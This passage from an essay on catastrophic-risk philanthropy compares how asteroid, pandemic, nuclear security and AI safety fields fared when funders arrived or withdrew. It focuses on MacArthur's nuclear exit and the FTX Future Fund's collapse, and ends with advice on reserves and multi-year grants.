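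B612 may have helped by drawing attention to asteroid risk. It may also have given NASA, which had many other missions to fund, a reason to put off buying a telescope that B612 had promised to provide. Neither effect is well documented, and they could have cancelled each other out.

A smaller gift worked much better. In 2008 the software billionaires Charles Simonyi and Bill Gates together gave $30 million to a planned survey telescope in Chile, now called the Vera C. Rubin Observatory. The money let work begin on the mirrors, which take years to make, well before the US National Science Foundation started paying for construction in 2014. Rubin should find very many asteroids, though it also has other scientific aims.

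The gift from Simonyi and Gates may not have been what secured the federal money, because American astronomers had already recommended the telescope. But the two men had to fund only a slow early step, whereas B612's donors had to pay for everything. When donors promise to fund a whole public project, they can discourage the government from funding it, even if they never raise the money themselves.

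### Pandemics

Private money for AI mostly came before public money, but donors who fund pandemic work now face a government that is pulling back. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Manufacturers can redesign these vaccines quickly for a new virus, which makes them useful in a pandemic. The cuts are part of a wider fall in public research funding. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that the White House's senior science adviser expected overall federal research funding to decline in 2027.

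By early September 2026, Coefficient Giving had committed about $150 million to biosecurity that year, less than a third of the value of the cancelled projects. Much private biosecurity money pays for other things, such as protective equipment and early detection. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity commitments have grown since the cuts, but its AI commitments were growing at least as fast, so the increase doesn't prove that it was responding to the cuts.

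One cancelled project found another funder. In May 2025 the health department cancelled a $590 million award to the vaccine company Moderna for work on flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. In December the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) offered up to $54.3 million for a late-stage trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine. That is about 9% of the original award, but it saved one of the most valuable parts of the work.

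The Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical foundation, helped launch the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) in 2017 alongside Germany, Japan and Norway. The two foundations promised $200 million of the first $460 million, and governments have since supplied most of CEPI's money. Helping to build an organisation that other governments could use when the United States withdrew may have been worth more than spending the same sum directly on vaccines.

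If private donors reliably rescue cancelled programmes, politicians will find it easier to cancel them. Replacing only the most urgent part of the funding, as CEPI did, limits this danger because voters still see that most of the money is missing. Donors can also pay for things that would be expensive to recreate, such as a trial ready to start or a team about to break up, and leave the routine costs to a future government.

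### The priorities of large traditional foundations

Institutions other than governments could also fill these gaps. In October 2025 ten foundations launched Humanity AI, a coalition that promised $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network lead it, and its members include the Ford, Mellon and Packard foundations. Its five priorities are democracy, education, the humanities and culture, work and the economy, and security.

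Humanity AI's promised funding averages $100 million a year, about 5% of what Manifund expects AI safety to receive in 2026. Four of its five priorities concern how AI will affect people's lives, not whether they survive. Only security clearly leaves room for catastrophic risks, and it also covers many ordinary dangers. So Humanity AI is unlikely to replace much of the money for technical research on advanced AI.

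The division isn't complete. The Packard Foundation supports the International Dialogues on AI Safety and contributed to the AI Safety Fund, alongside Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and four AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum puts the fund's total since late 2023 at just over $10 million. The Forum took over management when the fund's first manager announced its own closure, and it plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects.

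Humanity AI's members could make the most difference by funding groups that donors with AI-company fortunes are least suited to support, including critics of those companies and campaigners for strict liability laws. Ford or MacArthur depends much less on Anthropic's share price than an Anthropic employee does, although some members' money also comes from technology and any large endowment probably holds some technology shares.

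Both groups leave other gaps unfilled. Open Philanthropy's survey suggested ways to prepare for many disasters at once, such as storing more food, strengthening support between countries, and protecting people and knowledge so that survivors could rebuild. More than a decade later, such work still gets almost none of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, and Humanity AI's priorities don't cover it either. A donor who wants to fund work that nobody else will is more likely to find it here, or in nuclear risk, than in mainstream AI safety research.

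### Reich's argument from discovery

Despite his criticism of large-scale philanthropy, Rob Reich gives the best-known defence of foundations in *Just Giving* (2018). He argues that not having to please customers or voters, which normally looks like a defect in a foundation, can also be an advantage. Companies need profits and politicians need results before the next election, but a foundation can try an uncertain idea for 20 years. If the idea works, the public can decide through its government whether to adopt it, and if it fails, taxpayers have lost less than they would have in a national programme.

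There is some evidence that patient private funding encourages discovery. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private organisation, supports scientists for years and tolerates early failure. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) compared its scientists with similarly accomplished ones who relied on grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. The institute's scientists produced many more highly cited papers, but also more flops.

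AI safety closely fits the first half of Reich's account. Donors paid small institutes to study a danger that most officials would have found absurd, and a decade later governments were funding research on it. It fits the second half less well, because an experiment can inform the public only if someone reports the result. Funders in this field have published few results, so governments took up the subject with little evidence about which private projects had worked.

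The asteroid and pandemic cases fit Reich's defence less well. NASA's own scientists already had the idea for Sentinel but lacked the money, so it wasn't a discovery that NASA could adopt. B612's attempt failed because donors couldn't afford the project. CEPI's support for the bird flu vaccine was a rescue. These can still be good uses of private money, but they need a different defence.

### The objection that a few rich people set public priorities

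Private giving in the United States also uses public money. Suppose a donor in the top tax bracket gives a charity $1 million of shares that cost the donor almost nothing. Under 2026 federal rules, the deduction can save up to $350,000 of income tax, if the donor has enough income to use it. A donor who would otherwise have sold the shares also avoids up to $238,000 of tax on the gain. Taxpayers then bear up to 59% of the gift's cost, although the donor alone chooses the cause.

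Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raise a similar objection to this field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argue that a small, unrepresentative group has defined existential risk by its own disputed values, and that decisions affecting everyone need much wider participation. The concentration of money supports their concern. For example, when Good Ventures decided in 2024 not to fund research on digital minds, one couple's choice affected that research more than any public decision had.

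The objection becomes more serious when donors fund people who shape policy. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies, through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Officials with too little technical help may welcome these fellows, but a fellow in a legislator's office can influence a law before the public can judge the ideas behind it, which is not the kind of open experiment that Reich defends.

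Defenders can fairly reply that without a few donors choosing AI safety projects in 2014, almost nobody would have paid for them. The public would not have voted on the projects either, and a few companies would have decided how to build AI. Private donors widened the range of options, and elected governments still decided whether to create the AI Security Institute and AI Forge. This reply was very strong when the whole field cost a few million dollars a year, but it is weaker now that private funders expect to give far more in a single year than AI Forge has in total.

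Some protections against funder influence are easy to adopt. NSF used its normal merit review for the joint programme and barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking part in proposals. The Alignment Project names its backers and grantees, and it could also publish how much each backer gave. Publishing the amounts matters most for the AI companies, because they are helping to pay for research that a government may later use to decide how to regulate them.

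## What happened when large funders withdrew

Donors who care mainly about results should give more when another donor withdraws and less when a government starts funding the same work. Two withdrawals offer a rough test. The MacArthur Foundation, a large American funder, wound down its nuclear security funding between 2021 and 2023. The FTX Future Fund, which gave away the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried's money, collapsed within days in November 2022.

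### Measuring the replaced share

The replaced share is the rise in other funders' giving divided by the funding lost. If the departing funder used to give *L* a year, and the others' yearly giving goes from *O*₀ to *O*₁, the replaced share is

(*O*₁ − *O*₀) / *L*.

Suppose a field receives $50 million a year, including $20 million from one foundation. If the foundation leaves and the other funders increase their giving from $30 million to $36 million, they have replaced 30% of the loss.

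Several things can make this number misleading:

- A departing funder often makes generous final grants, so the loss looks small for a year or two.
- Inflation makes a dollar given today worth less than a dollar lost several years ago.
- Funders relabel their work. A course on AI for arms control experts could count as nuclear security or as AI safety.
- The field may already have been growing or shrinking. If the other funders in the example were raising their giving by 10% a year anyway, $3 million of their extra $6 million would have come without the exit, and the replaced share is only 15%.

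### Why MacArthur left nuclear security

After 2014, MacArthur moved much of its money into a few "big bets" with fixed end dates. Its nuclear bet aimed to reduce the world's reliance on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for a bomb. According to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, the programme gave $130.2 million to 94 organisations. In February 2021, MacArthur emailed its grantees that the programme would end.

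The MacArthur Foundation's official reason for withdrawing, given in *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*, is that a review found the programme would not meet its ambitious goals in time. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, told Inside Philanthropy that experts had worked on the same problem since the 1960s and that expecting a transformation in five to ten years could be unrealistic.

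But failing to meet those goals doesn't fully explain why MacArthur left the whole field. Christian Ruhl, then a grantmaker at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, discussed the exit in a reply to *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap* (Todd, 2024). He thought the bet on bomb materials was badly timed, partly because the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. As he understood it, internal politics and changing priorities drove the wider exit, not evidence about impact. The evaluators had warned against treating their report as a verdict on the field.

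Donors who considered filling the gap had to decide which explanation to believe. If MacArthur left because the work didn't help, replacing its money would have been a mistake. The charity evaluator SoGive consulted several experts in 2020. Most favoured filling the gap, though several of these worked for groups that needed the money. A minority thought that losing some organisations might make room for better ideas.

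### How much money the field lost

*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) estimated that private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues, including about $15 million (32%) from the MacArthur Foundation. The foundation reports roughly $100 million in nuclear grants from 2015 to 2020, or about $17 million a year, which is close to the $15 million estimate.

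Other counts make MacArthur look even more important. One put its share at 54% of the field's $51.9 million in funding in 2018, and another at 45% of $81 million. The counts probably differ because they include different grants and because some record a multi-year grant all at once. If MacArthur was giving $28 million a year, as the 2018 count implies, the shares of its funding that were replaced, given below, would all be roughly half as large.

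Philanthropic funding for nuclear issues was also falling before MacArthur announced its exit. A prediction-market question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, lists yearly totals from a database that funders maintain. They fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $49.8 million in 2019 and $33.5 million in 2020. The 2021 total was first listed as $27.2 million and later as $32.1 million, so totals for recent years can be too low until the database includes all the grants. The database has also included at least one very large grant from a US government agency, which may explain part of the earlier peak.

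MacArthur's final grants delayed the full loss of its funding. It committed about $30 million to a closing project for 2021 to 2023, or $10 million a year. It made its last nuclear grants in 2022, according to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*. The full loss of about $15 million a year therefore first appeared in 2023, two years after the announcement.

Todd estimated the field's funding at $30 million a year in 2024, down from $50 million. Pacific Forum's *The Pilot*, from 2026, gives $40 million to $50 million but predicts a further fall because of MacArthur's exit, so its figure probably mostly reflects funding before the exit.

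### Which nuclear groups suffered

Toma, who had worked with the field's main network of funders, was very confident that the exit would cause a massive and possibly irreversible loss of experts. But nobody seems to have published a count of the jobs that disappeared.

The evidence on the effects of MacArthur's exit is mixed. Rachel Bronson, then head of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called the exit disruptive. John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, said his group was stable and would adjust. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the largest groups in the field, spent $19.5 million in 2022 on revenue of $14 million. Its net assets of $79 million could cover such a deficit for years, and the deficit may have had nothing to do with MacArthur.

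Smaller groups were probably in more danger. Toma found that MacArthur supported several organisations that had few other major funders. Some groups turned to governments for money instead, but Open Nuclear Network's *Reclaiming Relevance* reports that government funding also began to shrink.

### What new funders added

At first, other donors looked likely to fill most of the gap. Longview Philanthropy hired Carl Robichaud, who had led nuclear grantmaking at the Carnegie Corporation of New York, to help run a new programme. *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* announced up to $10 million in initial grants, beginning with $1.6 million for the Council on Strategic Risks. Toma took the plan to mean about $10 million a year and forecast that a gap of only $5 million would remain.

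Most of that money was supposed to come from the FTX Future Fund. After FTX collapsed, Longview had about $500,000 for nuclear grants in 2023, according to Todd. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had raised its bar for grants and concentrated on AI and pandemics, so it didn't fill the gap either.

Funders began doing more in 2025. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reported that Carnegie, Longview, Founders Pledge and the foundation PAX sapiens would together distribute $10.2 million over two years. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists the first 12 grants, which total $5.44 million. They range from $190,000 to $680,000, and nine are below the $500,000 minimum the group had expected to set.

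Much of this money came from a funder already in the field. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026) lists $2.99 million of its own contributions to eight of the 12 projects, so the other funders supplied about $2.45 million.

Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* lists two clearly nuclear grants outside the consortium: $400,000 for research on how to end a nuclear war once it has begun, and $250,000 for a dialogue between American, Chinese and Russian experts. These grants bring the newcomers' identifiable giving to about $3.1 million. Longview doesn't publish a total for its nuclear fund, so the true figure could be higher.

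The table compares these amounts with the $15 million a year that MacArthur used to give.

| Basis of the estimate | Change in other funders' yearly giving | Replaced share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toma's forecast in 2022 | +$10M | 67% |
| Longview's nuclear budget for 2023 | +$0.5M | 3% |
| Field total of $30M in 2024, from Todd | −$2M | −13% |
| Newcomers' grants in the 2025–26 round | +$3.1M | 21% |
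| The same, if half of Carnegie's $8.2M was new | +$7.2M | 48% |

The third row assumes the other funders gave $32 million before the exit, which is Toma's total minus MacArthur's part. A negative share means those funders cut their giving too. The last row is generous. Carnegie has averaged about $4 million a year in nuclear grants since 1983, but that average includes decades when a dollar bought much more, and Carnegie was already one of the field's two largest funders when MacArthur left.

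The best estimate of the share for recent years is about a fifth. Adjusting for the roughly 30% rise in prices since the middle of the period that Toma's average covers lowers it to about 16%.

The shortage of money continues. The consortium received nearly 500 applications for its first round, and Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* values the promising ones at more than $68 million, over 12 times what the consortium awarded. Longview is raising money for this work, so it has a reason to call many proposals promising. But even if only a quarter of that sum deserved funding, the round would still have fallen $11.6 million short. The consortium held a second call in May 2026.

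Some of the gap in nuclear funding could close quickly. Founders Pledge's fund for global catastrophic risks received $8.25 million in 2025 but granted $1.68 million, and it had $7.46 million available in December. The fund also covers AI and pandemics, so only part of this money will go to nuclear work.

Vasco Grilo replied to Todd that losing this funding matters less than it seems. He estimated total spending on preventing nuclear war, including governments', at about $4 billion a year. By that estimate, losing every private dollar would cut the total by only 1.2%. Todd responded that only private donors can pay for certain work, such as lobbying a government to change its own policy. His argument is convincing for that kind of work, and much of the government money in such estimates goes to things like reactor safety. But it doesn't show that every group MacArthur funded was doing work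 a government couldn't pay for.

### The FTX Future Fund's sudden collapse

The Future Fund launched in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year. By the end of June it had reported 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, and by September its commitments had reached about $160 million. That was 16 times what the Long-Term Future Fund granted in all of 2022.

More than 100 regrantors helped the fund grow this fast. They made 168 of the grants, worth $31 million in total, or about $185,000 on average. The fund also held an open call, which attracted more than 1,700 applications, and it funded 69 of them.

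The amount of new money worried some people in the field. In April 2022 a forum post warned that people with no interest in the causes were applying because the money seemed easy to get. It also repeated hearsay about online groups that helped applicants game the process. The open call rejected 96% of applications, which suggests that the money wasn't easy for everyone to get. The fund collapsed before anyone could learn how many of its grants had gone to opportunists.

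On 10 November 2022 the staff of the FTX Future Fund resigned and said the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. Some grantees had already hired staff or left jobs in expectation of money that never came.

Grantees that had already been paid could also lose the money. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's managers try to recover certain gifts made in the two years before it failed, to repay creditors. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, the former parent of METR, said it would return a $1.25 million grant.

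### Who stepped in after FTX

Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX funding, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered them its fast grants. But Open Philanthropy also paused most of its other new commitments on existential risk for more than two months while it worked out a higher bar for grants. It was the donor best placed to replace Bankman-Fried, but it had less to give by then because Facebook's parent company, Meta, lost almost two thirds of its market value in 2022.

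The Survival and Flourishing Fund was too small to make up the difference. Manifund reports that the fund distributed $33 million in 2023 and $41 million in 2024. Even if all the 2023 money had been new, it would have replaced only 21% of the $160 million that the Future Fund had committed by September 2022. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund also began in 2023, but it gave only about $7 million in 2023 and 2024 combined, based on rough estimates from Manifund.

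AI safety grantmakers suddenly ran short of money in 2023. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* found that the field had come to depend even more on Open Philanthropy, and that AI safety offered many more opportunities than before.

Funding later recovered, though mostly for reasons unrelated to the gap FTX left. Coefficient Giving reports that its funding for AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. If the Future Fund would have given AI safety $50 million a year, this increase alone equals 366% of the lost annual funding. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt, and Coefficient Giving would probably have expanded its AI work anyway. The 2025 increase also did little to help researchers who had lost grants in 2022.

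### Why the two fields fared so differently

| | Nuclear security after MacArthur | AI safety after FTX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other large donors | Carnegie and several smaller funders | Good Ventures and Tallinn |
| Notice | About three years | None |
| Interest among donors | Weak, despite the war in Ukraine | Grew quickly after ChatGPT |
| Where staff could go | Government, universities, other policy work | AI companies, often for higher pay |
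| What followed | Perhaps a fifth replaced by 2025–26 | A shortage in 2023, then rapid growth |

Advance notice isn't enough for a field to recover from losing a large funder. Nuclear groups had three years to prepare, received final grants and got help finding new donors, yet other funders replaced little of the money. Although AI safety groups had no warning, their field was larger than ever within three years.

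MacArthur's other programmes suggest that advance notice helps mainly when another donor is ready to give. The foundation was also leaving criminal justice and climate work, which had more donors to approach, and Inside Philanthropy reports that the foundation's talks with other donors had already brought new support for both fields. The evidence is thin, since the only amount reported is a $1.5 million grant to one climate group.

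When funding stops, groups whose staff can easily find other jobs can fall apart faster, but they may also be easier to rebuild. An AI safety researcher who loses a grant may join a company within weeks, but there are many more researchers to hire when money returns. Nuclear specialists have fewer well-paid alternatives and may stay longer on poor pay. Once they have gone, it can take decades to train people with the same knowledge of treaties and foreign officials.

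Two cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered. Growing interest in AI is probably the most important, because it explains why donors who weren't trying to replace FTX gave money. A field whose donors are losing interest can't count on new donors like these when a large funder withdraws.

### If the dominant funder left AI safety

Coefficient Giving accounts for $1 billion of the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects AI safety to receive in 2026. If it withdrew and other funders replaced 20% of its giving, as happened in nuclear security, the field would keep $1.05 billion, or 57% of the expected total.

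The other funders would have to give an extra $200 million, 24% more than they already plan to. They might manage it, because many new donors are arriving. But much of the new wealth is in AI shares. A crash in those shares could hurt the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's employees and Jaan Tallinn at the same time, just as the fall in Meta's share price coincided with the failure of FTX.

A second large funder would therefore help most if its money came from a different source and its staff made their own judgements. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* suggests that $1 billion in a foundation independent of Open Philanthropy could be worth several times as much as the same sum added to Open Philanthropy. That is a guess, but the nuclear case makes it more plausible, because that field had only one other private funder of MacArthur's size.

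### Reserves, longer grants and several funders

The simplest way for a group to protect itself is to save. Suppose a group spends $4 million a year, 60% of it from one funder, and holds six months of spending, or $2 million, in reserve. If that funder withdraws, the group loses $200,000 a month, and the reserve can cover the loss for ten months. If it loses two funders who together supply 90% of its budget, the reserve lasts less than seven months. That may be long enough to find new donors in a growing field, but not in a shrinking one.

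Donors often discourage groups from building reserves, because a group with money in the bank appears to need less funding. They could solve this by agreeing on a reasonable reserve, such as six to twelve months of spending, and leaving it out when they judge how much a group needs.

Funders can also hold reserves. Founders Pledge supports a Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests money for future needs and counts a major funder's exit as one possible reason to spend it. The fund helped pay for Toma's report. A shared reserve needs less money than separate ones if groups run into trouble at different times, but it could run out quickly if a dominant funder withdrew from all of them at once.

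Multi-year grants give a group time to plan. Tierney valued MacArthur's because his group didn't have to apply every year. But these grants protect a group only if the funder can still pay, and some of the Future Fund's commitments suddenly became worthless. A grantee with a three-year grant from a donor whose wealth is in one company's shares should ask for more of the money at the start, or ask the donor to put the full amount into a donor-advised fund so that the donor can't take it back.

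Nuclear donors have most openly adopted the remedy of having several funders for each project. At least two funders support 11 of the consortium's first 12 grants. But Carnegie pays more than half the cost of each of the eight projects it supports, from 57% of the Atlantic Council's grant to all of Search for Common Ground's. If Carnegie left, the other funders would have to more than double their contributions to keep those projects going. The number of funders is therefore a poor measure of how safe a grant is. A better measure is how much of a group's budget would remain if its largest funder left, and whether the others could afford to give more that year.
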